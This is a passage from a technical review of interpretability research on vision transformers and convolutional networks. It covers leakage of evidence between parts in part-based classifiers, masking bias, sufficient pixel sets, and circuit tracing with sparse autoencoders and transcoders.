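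Some indirect evidence suggests that the ability matters beyond the anagrams. Models with higher scores relied more on the object and less on the background in a set of altered ImageNet photographs (a correlation of 0.76), and they were less affected by visual noise (0.81). Preference for shape over texture correlated less strongly with both (0.32 and 0.62). But the high-scoring models also differ from the others in training data, objective and often size, any of which could improve several abilities at once.

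A more direct test would use photographs and leave the parts whole. Researchers could move a cat's ears below its eyes, fill the gaps with matching fur, and measure how much the "cat" logit drops. To control for damage caused by the editing itself, they could compare this with the drop after moving the same ears a similar distance to another plausible place on the head. Measuring the logit would also detect losses too small to change the model's answer, which the accuracy figures from shuffled photographs can't show.

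## Does the evidence credited to a part come from that part?

An explanation such as "cat, because of this ear" assumes that the vectors at the ear's position hold evidence from the ear. In a transformer, attention may also have brought evidence from the whiskers or the carpet into those vectors. Researchers use the term leakage for cases where evidence credited to one region came from others. Even when a classifier with leakage is accurate and highlights a sensible part, the explanation can be wrong about why it output "cat".

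### Encoding each part alone

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested transformers designed to explain their own classifications. These classifiers score separate regions of a photograph, often by comparing them with learned examples of parts called prototypes, and report each score as that region's share of the evidence. The isolation test deletes all patches outside a region from the sequence, instead of painting over them, and runs the remaining patches through the network with the class token and registers. If an ear's score depended only on the ear, isolating the ear would not change the score.

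On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, existing part-based classifiers lost 33 to 82 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows accuracy for four of them and for SOP, a model that already encodes groups of features separately. For the last column, Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last blocks and the final classifier with the regions isolated.

| Classifier | Original | Isolated | Isolated and retrained |
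|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

Isolation removes leaked evidence, but it also gives the network an input unlike its training inputs, and either change could lower accuracy. Retraining helps to separate the two effects. PDiscoFormer regained 29 of the 33 points it had lost, so its parts contain most of what the task needs, even though the original network depended on exchange between them. ProtoViT, whose regions are small neighbourhoods of patches, regained little, but it reached 44.8% in isolation when Tomczyk and colleagues replaced those regions with their own parts. Whether a region contains enough evidence therefore depends heavily on how the regions are defined.

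As with birds, isolation with retraining lowered accuracy on photographs of cat and dog breeds, from 94.7% to 91.3% for PDiscoFormer and from 93.3% to 69.9% for ProtoPNet.

A second test works on the pixels. For each part, Tomczyk and colleagues made one photograph with only that part left and another with only that part removed. The ear's score should stay the same in the first and disappear in the second. In the part-based classifiers, between 8% and 52% of the credited evidence changed when the other parts were removed. In the examples they illustrate, 75% to 95% of a part's evidence remained after they replaced its pixels with the average colour. The averages over 200 photographs ranged more widely, from 62% to 108%, depending on the model and on whether they filled the gap with colour, blur or noise. (A figure above 100% means that the total rose.)

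Evidence that remains after its part is removed did not necessarily leak from elsewhere. ProtoViT kept 82.5% of a part's evidence when that part was removed, but the evidence also changed by only 9.8% when all the other parts were removed. A similarity score would behave this way if it stayed high for almost any picture, or if either the part or its surroundings were enough to keep it high. A comparison within one design gives better evidence of leakage. Tomczyk and colleagues' own model kept 86.0% of a part's evidence when the patches could all attend to one another, and 5.9% when each part was isolated.

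Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, also found leakage, using linear classifiers trained to read properties such as "has a black bill" from the tokens of a single part. They compared the average precision for the matching part, here the head, with that for wrong parts, such as the wing. A larger gap means that the parts are more specific. When DINOv3 had processed the whole photograph, the gap was only 0.019 for birds and 0.036 for faces. When each part could attend only to itself, the gap rose to 0.070 for birds and 0.266 for faces.

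A low score alone doesn't prove leakage, so it needs to be compared with the isolated score. A bird's wing gives information about its bill, since both depend on the species, whereas a smile gives little information about a hat. The effect of isolation also varies between models. In MAE, isolation raised the score for birds only from 0.033 to 0.040.

### A logit made of parts and pairs

Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, in which such leakage can't occur. It crops the photograph to the object and divides the object into up to six parts. Each part passes through the transformer alone, with its position measured from its own centre. In the larger version, which has 40 blocks, two parts can meet only in the last four, and only in a separate calculation for that pair. The logit is then an exact sum:

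logit = Σ s · wₖ · (cos(fₖ, Pₖ) − 1) + Σ (s′/E) · (cos(fᵤᵥ, Qᵤᵥ) − 1)

The first sum runs over parts and the second over pairs of parts. The vector fₖ describes part k, Pₖ is the class's prototype for that part, and wₖ is the share of the object that the part covers. Similarly, fᵤᵥ describes the pair of parts u and v, Qᵤᵥ is the class's prototype for that pair, and E is the number of pairs. The model learns the scales s and s′. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and smaller otherwise, so each term penalizes a mismatch, and the model chooses the class with the smallest total penalty.

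Suppose that a cat's ear and eye are the only parts, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and that s is 20 and s′ is 10. If the ear's cosine with the cat prototype is 0.8, its term is 20 × 0.6 × (0.8 − 1) = −2.4. Invented cosines for the other terms give:

| Term | Cat | Dog | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | −2.4 | −6.0 | 3.6 |
| Eye | −2.4 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Ear and eye | −1.0 | −4.0 | 3.0 |
| Logit | −5.8 | −12.0 | 6.2 |

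The ear counts towards "cat", the eye counts slightly towards "dog", and the pair adds 3 points for "cat". Painting over the eye changes the eye term and the pair term, but the ear term stays at −2.4.

Tests on real photographs support this. The rank correlation between a part's stated contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a part with the same part from another class, the new part's term favoured the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases on the datasets of similar classes, and the original class in at most 0.5%. The model still uses features of the whole object to draw the boundaries between parts, so the shape of the "ear" region could carry a little information from outside that region.

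The gain from adding pairs of parts shows how far single parts suffice. With the transformer's weights frozen, isolated parts alone reached 89.2% accuracy on CUB, and adding the pair terms raised this to 90.0%. On the quarter of photographs where a parts-only model was least certain between its top two classes, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 68.3%. These photographs account for about 0.7 of the 0.8-point overall gain, so pairs add little when the parts-only model is more certain. Retraining the last blocks raised the full model's accuracy to 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for the same model with unrestricted attention.

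These small differences are little evidence of whether the arrangement of parts matters. When a bird is divided into six parts, the whole head may be one part, and the network can use any arrangement within it. The pair calculation receives each part's positions relative to that part's own centre, so it has no direct information about which part is above the other. It can detect that a certain head occurs with a certain wing, but it can hardly detect that the head is in the wrong place.

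A pair term can also depend on two parts that don't interact in the sense defined at the beginning. If covering the ear lowered the pair term by 2, covering the eye lowered it by 1, and covering both lowered it by 3, the interaction would be zero. The gain of 0.8 points may therefore include evidence from single parts that the pair calculation extracts better. Bird species also often differ in the colour or pattern of a single part, which makes CUB a favourable case for using individual parts alone.

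### Class information in background patches

Information about an object can also leak into patches outside it. Shi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each patch token and the class token, and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the bounding box around the object. It did in 42.7% of photographs for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and in 68.4% for a ResNet, for which they used the pooled vector instead of a class token. Adding registers to the transformer left its figure about the same, at 41.5%.

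Suppose the patch most similar to the class token shows carpet. The carpet itself may be evidence for a cat, because people often photograph cats indoors, or attention may have copied information about the cat into the carpet's token. Masking the carpet in the photograph distinguishes these explanations, because it removes any evidence from the carpet itself but leaves the cat's pixels intact.

Shi and colleagues masked image patches in order of similarity to the class token and reran the network. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar, did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it by about a point. Masking 70% of them, starting with the least similar, lowered accuracy by up to 60 points. Both procedures cover the same amount of the image, so damage from masking alone can't easily explain the difference. The result favours the second reading, that the tokens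 store object evidence in the background.

Long-range attention spreads object information into the background, but it also helps classification. When Shi and colleagues trained a smaller transformer whose patches could attend only within small windows, the most similar patch lay on the object in 59.8% of photographs instead of 50.1%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

The masking test doesn't show that the class token uses the stored copies. A masked patch still has a token, and attention can write information about the cat into it as before. Testing whether the class token uses the copies requires removing tokens inside the network, after the tokens have exchanged information.

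Wyatt and colleagues did this in the deletion experiment described earlier. They also computed how much of the patches' positive effect on the answer lay outside the object's box, on a scale where 1 means the effect is spread evenly over the image. In DeiT, which classifies from the class token alone, the value was 0.36 when they deleted patches before the first block and 0.37 when they deleted them before block 9. If the class token depended mainly on copies in the background, the later value should have been much higher.

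In one experiment on DINOv3, researchers deleted patches at the start of the network to find the quarter that mattered most. They then kept only that quarter, removing the other patches before a chosen block. The model gave its original answer for about 98% of photographs, whichever block they chose. It therefore didn't need background copies in the other patches, although the class token and registers remained and could have held copies.

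Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, intervened even later, after the image encoder had finished. They replaced selected patch tokens with an average token before passing them to a language model, which had to list the objects in the picture. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, replacing the object's tokens, about 8% of the total, lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it only to 56.6%, and replacing the high-norm tokens did not lower it.

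Most of the usable evidence about an object seems to stay at the object's position. Replacing one more ring of tokens around the object reduced LLaVA's accuracy further, to 11.3%, which suggests that some object information had spread to neighbouring tokens. But LLaVA's language model can combine evidence from many tokens, so it may use the patches differently from a classifier that reads one class token.

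### Several parts together, or any one of several sets

Even if the ear's score comes entirely from the ear, the ear may be only part of one of several correct explanations for the network's answer. The network might need the ear, eye and whiskers together, or it might recognize a cat equally well from either the ear and eye or the whiskers and fur. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) examined this in 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the original class probability when the rest of the image was blurred.

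Jiang and colleagues took sets of image squares that were sufficient for a classification, removed squares one at a time, and counted how many of the smaller sets kept at least half the original probability. Suppose ear, eye and whiskers together give "cat" a probability of 0.9. If the probability falls to 0.7 without the ear, the network accumulates evidence from the parts, which they call compositional. If it falls to 0.1, the network needs all three parts. Such a network can still recognize a cat whose ear is hidden if another set, such as whiskers and fur, is also sufficient. They call this reliance on alternative sets disjunctive.

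| Model | Sufficient sets found | Squares per set | Smaller sets keeping half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Six to eight squares cover about an eighth to a sixth of the image. The newer ResNet needed fewer squares at once but had more alternative sets to rely on. Swin and the ordinary DeiT used larger sets, and their confidence fell more gradually as squares were removed. "Compositional" here describes evidence that accumulates gradually, which is closer to the additive view than to a configural one. The remaining squares always stayed in their original places, so the experiment didn't test whether their arrangement mattered.

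Larger sets have more subsets, which inflates the last column for some models. One comparison avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues trained two versions of a ConvNeXt that differed in normalisation, a step that rescales activity inside the network. Layer normalisation rescales all channels of an image together, while batch normalisation rescales each channel separately across many images. The two versions had equally many sufficient sets of nearly the same size (6.6 and 6.5 squares), but the count of smaller sets was 3,090 with layer normalisation and only 673 with batch normalisation. Whether a network adds up evidence gradually therefore depends on more than the choice between convolution and attention.

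Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object that a set of pixels can count as sufficient even if it changes the network's top answer. If a network originally gives "cat" a probability of 0.4, a set that gives it 0.36 passes the 90% threshold even if "dog" now gets 0.5. They instead looked for small sets that preserve the top answer. Across 15 models, these sets covered 5% to 25% of the image on average. Inception models needed the most pixels, and the largest ConvNeXt and EVA models needed the fewest (EVA is a family of transformers). A network that can classify a cat from 5% of the image doesn't need most of the cat's parts, though it may use them when they are visible.

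*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) translates sufficient sets for a ResNet-50 into named parts, giving rules such as "head, wing and beak" for a kind of bird, and also gives rules about relations, such as "head above body". But a bird's head is usually above its body, so the relation will appear in most sets that contain both parts, whether or not the network uses it. Testing whether the network uses the relation would require moving the head in the image.

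### When the mask changes the answer

Most of these experiments hide part of a photograph, and a mask can itself change a network's scores, as it did for the garden spider described earlier. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-pixel squares in a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 classified the result as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. With a quarter of the image hidden, most of its wrong labels had little to do with the original object. A researcher who covered a cat's ear this way might conclude that the ear was essential, even though the black squares had caused the error.

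The pattern of the masked areas also matters. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that hiding random squares lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy faster than hiding the most important regions first. If masks only removed evidence, hiding the most important regions first should have done more harm. Scattered squares may have lowered accuracy faster because they create many more artificial edges than one connected patch.

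With a transformer, researchers can avoid this problem by deleting a patch's token, which leaves no blank area in the input. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer treated this way mostly kept its prediction or gave a related one. Painting over the pixels can still make a transformer misclassify an image. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a transformer correctly classified as containing a tumour. After they blacked out irrelevant areas, it classified the scan as "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

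Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias by adding a linear correction to the logits, trained to make the answer for a masked image match the answer for the complete one. But the training target stays the same even when the mask covers the tumour, so the correction could also hide a real loss of evidence.

A mask can err in the other direction by leaving evidence behind. In IsoPartFormer, nothing can leak in from other parts, so any evidence that remains after a part is covered must come almost entirely from the covering. The remaining evidence was 5.9% when Tomczyk and colleagues covered the part with a plain colour and 18.8% when they used a blurred copy. A blurred ear still looks somewhat like an ear. Jiang and colleagues found their sufficient sets against a blurred background, so the supposedly hidden parts may have contributed to the sets' success.

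Jain and colleagues found that retraining ResNets on incomplete images, so that holes are part of the training data, greatly reduced the problem. But the retrained network may no longer use the same evidence as the original. After SOP was retrained with its regions isolated, it classified more birds correctly than the original did, so the retraining must have taught it to use evidence in those regions that it had previously missed.

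## How much of the path from local feature to class has been traced?

Tracing the whole path from the edges in the cat photograph to the "tabby cat" logit would require knowing which features each layer contains, how strongly each feature affects the features in the next layer, and where in the photograph each one is active. The circuits traced in InceptionV1 cover only a few layers at a time. Since 2025, several groups have tried to cover all the layers of a vision transformer at once.

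*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes the most complete attempt to trace the path from local features to a class. Its residual replacement model represents the residual stream at each layer as a list of dictionary features and finds which features led to a given class.

### A dictionary for every layer

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on three transformers: DINOv2, CLIP and a standard classifier trained on ImageNet labels (ViT in the tables below). They kept an autoencoder only if it left less than 15% of a layer's activity unexplained. They hand-labelled 200 features in each of 11 layers per model, about 6,600 in total, by looking at the patches and images that activated each feature most. The patches are essential for early layers, where a feature may respond to a single patch in an image.

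The labels showed the shift with depth described earlier, from colours and lines to parts and objects. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the patch grid is well aligned with the corner and doesn't split it between patches. Moving a cat a few pixels could therefore change which early features detect the tip of its ear, whereas a convolutional filter would detect the tip in either place. A feature in layer 5 (counting from 0) responds to the foreheads of many animals, so by the middle of the network some features already represent a part despite large differences in its appearance.

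Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. The researchers rated 640 randomly chosen features and neurons per layer without knowing which were which, and 16 people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found the features clearer than the neurons in every layer, but ratings were generally lower in the middle layers than at either end of the network. Some middle-layer features responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points.

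Transcoders are also least accurate in the middle layers. In a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, the cross-layer transcoders that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the MLPs' output in the first and last layers, but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. Restricting attention to nearby patches did the most damage in DINOv2's middle blocks, which suggests that the layers whose features people find hardest to name are also the ones that bring distant parts together.

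### Working back from the class

The residual replacement model connects a feature u in one layer to a feature d in the next with this formula:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m, the class score, is the logit of the class minus the average logit of all classes, and u′ is the median activity of u across the dataset. One derivative is the change in the class score per unit of d, and the other is the change in d per unit of u. Suppose a whisker feature has an activity of 3 and a median of 0. If each unit of it adds 0.5 to a "cat face" feature, and each unit of "cat face" adds 2 to the class score, the importance of the connection is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. This estimates how much the score would fall if the whisker feature dropped to its median, counting only its effect through "cat face".

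The search for a circuit starts in the last layer, where the researchers keep the few features that matter most to the class. In the layer before, they add up each feature's connections to the features already kept, then keep the features with the highest totals. They repeat this until they reach the first layer.

An older method ranks each feature by its connections to all later features, while the new one counts only connections to features in the circuit. Suppose a grass feature's connections total 6, but only 0.1 of that goes to features in the circuit, while a whisker feature's connections to the circuit total 3. The older method would choose the grass feature, and the new one would choose the whisker feature. Slopes in vision transformers are noisy, so the researchers correct them by removing or rescaling some of the paths that contribute to them.

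### What the test scores mean

The researchers tested their circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. One measure, faithfulness, is the share of the class score that the circuit produces without the other features:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with no features) / (score with all features − score with no features)

If these scores are 8 with the circuit, 2 with no features and 10 with all of them, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%. The other measure, which they call causality, tests the connections. They remove the circuit's features from one layer and measure how much activity the circuit's features in later layers lose. If the activity of the "cat face" feature falls from 4 to 1.8, it has lost 55%.

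| | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Causality, selected features | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Causality, random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

High faithfulness means that the selected features together are nearly enough to produce the class score, but not that every arrow in the diagram is right. When the researchers removed the circuit's earlier features, a little under half of the later features' activity remained on average. That activity must come from features outside the circuit or from the part of the stream that the dictionaries fail to capture. This test measures causality, which is weaker than faithfulness in these circuits but more relevant to how whiskers lead to "cat". A method first developed for convolutional networks produced ViT circuits with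 a similar causality of 57.2%, but a faithfulness of only 56.3%.

The faithfulness scores also don't describe the small circuits in the paper's diagrams. Each score is the area under a curve covering circuits of 11 sizes, from no features to all of them. Randomly chosen neurons scored almost exactly 25% in all three models, which is the area if a circuit recovers nothing until it contains half of the neurons, then improves in a straight line to 100%. So circuits with at least half of all features apparently get half of the weight in each score.

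On that scale, a score of 94% implies that a tenth of the features can recover more than half of the class score. But ViT's dictionaries can contain 3,000 or more features per layer, so a tenth is around 300. The paper's main example has only three features per layer, and circuits that small contribute about a thousandth of the total score.

### A circuit for a tabby cat

One of the published circuits explains why ViT classified a particular photograph as a tabby cat. These are the features that the researchers name, with layers counted from 0:

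| Layers | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Fur texture |
| 2 to 5 | Whiskers |
| 8 | Whiskers, cat's eye |
| 9 | Cat's face, cat's stripes, animal fur |
| 10 | Tabby cat |

The whisker and eye features in layer 8 contribute strongly to the cat-face feature in layer 9. The face, stripes and fur then contribute to the "tabby cat" feature in layer 10, which supports the class. This path from local features through parts to an object is consistent with the view that the network assembles objects from parts. Fur and stripes also contribute to "tabby cat" without first becoming part of a face, which is consistent with the network adding up several kinds of evidence.

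Whisker features appear in layers 2 to 5 and again in layer 8, so this local feature seems to last through most of the network. The diagram shows no whisker feature in the last two layers, but it may have ranked too low to be among the few features shown. A circuit for a hare in DINOv2 has an "animal whiskers" feature in its last layer, along with one for the hare's face, so a local feature seems to contribute to the class at the end of that network alongside a more abstract one.

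The label "whiskers" is least certain in layer 2. In the same network's circuit for a street sign, features at that depth represent letters as combinations of curves. So the supposed whisker feature might respond to any thin, pale lines, and specificity to cats might emerge only in later layers.

Each layer also has its own dictionary, so the whisker features in layers 2 and 8 are separate, though they share a label. To see whether the residual stream carries features forward, the researchers compared the directions of features in successive layers of a circuit for a Granny Smith apple. For every feature in the circuit, the feature with the most similar direction in the next layer was also in the circuit. In all but three pairs of layers, the strongest connections also joined the most similar features. In one of the exceptions, two features had similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 to a feature in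 the next layer, but their sum had a similarity of 0.62, which suggests that the network combined them. A similar check on the tabby circuit would help show whether the residual stream carries the whisker signal forward or later layers compute it again.

Some part detectors contribute to more than one class. The DINOv2 circuits for a hare and a goose contain the same "animal eye" features in layers 4 and 5. The tabby circuit comes from one photograph, and the researchers warn that the model may reach the same class by different paths for different images. For example, a cat with its face turned away would need a circuit without whisker features.

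### What averages and slopes leave out

The residual replacement model averages each feature's activity over all tokens. If an ear feature has an activity of 7 in two of the 196 patches and 0 elsewhere, its average over the patches is 14/196, or about 0.07. The average is the same whether the ears are above or below the eyes. The tabby circuit shows that whiskers and an eye contribute to a face, but not whether they have to be in the right places.

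Position does enter the calculation before the averaging removes it. The importance of a connection is a sum over all pairs of tokens:

I(u → d) = Σᵢ Σⱼ I(uᵢ → dⱼ)

Suppose whiskers beside the nose add 3 to the importance of the whisker–face connection, and a whisker-like twig in a corner subtracts 1. The total is 2, the same as if two patches had added 1 each. The researchers computed only the totals because this is about 200 times faster and many tokens contain similar features. They acknowledge that some interactions between tokens could matter.

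Some of the network's early position features respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the whole grid. In one circuit, such features help produce another that responds to the left side of an object. However, the importance formula assigns zero importance to a feature that is equally active in every photograph, because u − u′ is then 0. A detector for the top row of patches may therefore score close to 0 even if the network relies on it.

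The slopes cause a separate problem. Suppose the whisker and eye features both have an activity of 2 and a median of 0, and compare two ways of computing "cat face":

| | Cat face | Without whiskers | Without eye | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whiskers + eye | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| whiskers + eye − 3, but never below 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whiskers and an eye count separately toward the face feature in the first row, while the second row requires both. But the slope is 1 for whiskers and for the eye in both rows, so if "cat face" affects the class equally in each case, the two circuit diagrams are identical. The only difference is the constant −3, and the researchers leave constants out of their main analysis. They note that these terms reflect interactions between features and suggest studying them in future work. We therefore can't tell from the published circuits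 whether the network adds up evidence or requires certain combinations.

### Circuits built from transcoders

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* uses transcoders, which imitate the MLPs, to study how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a red face with fire. The researchers chose icons because they have little background. For each concept, they took ten icons and traced the score for the right word back through the model, following only connections that raised the score.

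One method measures how much each feature contributes by giving the final score a value of 1 and passing it backward through the network. If two features contribute to the score with strengths of 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25, and each then divides its share among its own inputs. In CLIP, most of this value went through the early and middle layers. Features for colours, simple shapes and textures received the largest share at every depth, although the shares for objects, abstract ideas and text grew towards the final layers.

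The researchers then added noise to the paths with the most flow. When the affected features accounted for half of the total flow, fairly strong noise cut the probability of the right word to about a seventh. The same amount of noise in randomly chosen features had a far smaller effect. However, to restore almost the full score, the researchers had to keep the most active 3% to 4% of the features outside the circuit as well as the circuit itself.

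These results show that the traced features matter, but they are weaker evidence that the labels describe those features correctly. A language model listed the contents of each icon, and the researchers labelled features by how well their activity matched the lists. They allowed only labels for things present in the icon at hand, so a feature that responds to both red things and circles would appear as "red" in an icon without circles. This makes the paths look tidier than the features are. Following only positive connections also hides inhibition, which plays a large part in InceptionV1's dog-head circuit. Like the residual replacement model, the study averages activity over patches.

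Chatzoudis and colleagues also average over patches, and their method measures each layer's contribution rather than tracing a chain of named features. Their accuracy tests indicate where such a chain would be hardest to build. In the model with 32-pixel patches, replacing the MLPs with transcoders for all tokens from block 7 on left accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes at about 80%, but replacing them from block 3 on lowered it to 75.36%. The errors come mostly from the early and middle blocks, where the network processes local features. Smaller patches reduce the loss. In a model with 16-pixel patches, replacing every MLP with one version of the transcoders lowered accuracy only from 84.34% to 83.12%.

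### Methods that keep positions

Circuit tracing in models that answer questions about images keeps track of position. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for the language model inside Gemma 3 4B. Each feature in their graphs belongs to a particular layer and token. In one experiment, they showed the model a picture of Mars, suppressed the features for Mars and activated those they had found for Earth. The later features and the model's answer changed to match Earth.

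However, Yang and colleagues start tracing only after a separate image encoder has processed the picture. The encoder divides the picture into 4,096 patches, mixes information between them, and then pools them into 256 tokens, each covering a square of 4 by 4 patches. By then, a token at the ear's position may contain information about the whole cat. The researchers tried to trace each token's information back to its source by following attention through the encoder, but the resulting maps sometimes missed the relevant region. They also sorted features into circuits by hand, and often found many near-duplicates among the visual features.

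Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, tested the link to positions more directly in the same model. They used transcoders to find the ten patches that mattered most for a word in a caption, then removed those patches. In their examples, the word became less probable, and the drop was larger than when they chose the patches with sparse autoencoders. As a control, they paired unrelated pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?", and removing the top-ranked patches made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the paths start from relevant regions, but it also doesn't show how the image encoder combined the parts.

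The best example of a graph that keeps positions throughout comes from an image generator. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced features in FLUX.1, which has 1,024 image positions at the resolution used, and treated the same feature at two positions as two separate points in the graph. A typical graph for one feature at one position, such as "cat eyes", had about 10,000 points and took about 40 minutes to compute on a powerful processor, compared with a few seconds per image for the residual replacement model.

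Mazur and colleagues then make the graphs readable by merging the points that belong to the same feature, while keeping a map of where that feature was active. They warn that merging can hide contributions that cancel out. They also take the attention weights as given, so a graph can show that information passed from one patch to another, but not why the network connected those patches.

| Study | Network | End point | Positions |
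|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | ViT, DINOv2, CLIP | Object class | Averaged |
| *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* | CLIP, DINOv2 | Abstract word | Averaged |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | CLIP | Output of each MLP | Averaged |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Next word | Kept, but only after the image encoder |
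| Damianos and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Word in a caption | Kept, but only after the image encoder |
| Mazur and colleagues | FLUX.1 | One feature at one position | Kept, then merged |

None of these studies traces an object class back to the first layer of an image encoder while keeping the positions of the parts. The amount of computation need not prevent this, since a classifier with 197 tokens has far fewer than FLUX.1. Researchers could use the fast method to choose a few hundred features for the tabby cat class, then calculate the connections between individual patches for only those features.

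### Features that change layers during training

A circuit describes one network at one moment, usually after training. Järve and colleagues found that features can move to earlier layers during training. They counted a feature as having moved if the average layer in which they could detect it shifted by more than one layer. Most moves came early in training, and no more than about 4% of a layer's features moved deeper at any point. The late layers settled first, and the early ones remained less stable.

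Features also became more specific to classes during training. After the first pass through the training images, 70 of the 825 sorted features clearly belonged to a single class. By the end of training, 461 of 1,406 did. The study found no notable link between a feature's type and whether it moved.

So finding whiskers in layer 2 of the tabby circuit does not necessarily mean that each layer has a fixed role. Earlier in training, the same network might have detected them only in layer 4. The study covered only the class token, though, and features in the patch tokens may move between layers differently.

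### Are dictionary features the network's own units?

All these circuits depend on the dictionary dividing the network's activity roughly as the network itself does. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and found that some captured information the smaller one had missed. They also trained autoencoders on the features themselves and found that many could be split further, often into meaningful parts. If image models are similar, a larger dictionary might divide "tabby cat" into "cat" and "striped coat", which would add a step to the circuit. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

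A more basic doubt is whether the features reflect anything the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading types found only 7% to 9% of these features, although they explained about 71% of the variation. An accurate reconstruction, such as the 85% that the residual replacement model required, therefore does not guarantee that the features are right.

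Korznikov and colleagues used real model activity to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which either the features' directions or their activity patterns were fixed at random. The random versions did nearly as well on interpretability (0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

This weakens the argument that dictionaries are useful in vision transformers because people find their features easier to interpret than neurons. The circuit results are harder to dismiss, because circuits of dictionary features were far more faithful than circuits of neurons chosen by the same method (94.1% against 61.4% in ViT, and 82.3% against 32.4% in CLIP). But the random baseline in that study selected features at random from a trained dictionary. A more informative baseline would build circuits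 from a dictionary of random directions. If these were nearly as faithful, the high scores would be weak evidence about the network's own features.

The labels given to features are another source of error. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of naming a feature after the images that activate it above some threshold. When strong activity is rare, many of those images lie just above the threshold, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of them and change what the feature seems to represent. In a simulated example, slightly raising the target level of activity changed the selection 1.3 to 2.2 times as much with a sharp threshold as with a method that gives images gradually more weight as activity rises. So a feature labelled "whiskers" from its strongest examples might respond to other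 things at the moderate activity levels common in ordinary photographs.

Some findings hold even if the features are not the network's own units. The residual replacement model's circuit for a freight car included a feature for graffiti, which often covers freight cars in ImageNet. The researchers removed this feature and one similarly misleading feature for each of six other classes. The network's ability to tell real members of these classes from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect), while its ImageNet accuracy stayed almost the same (0.849 to 0.848). They had found each feature in a single photograph, but removing it helped on others too. The class scores therefore depended on those feature directions in the late layers.
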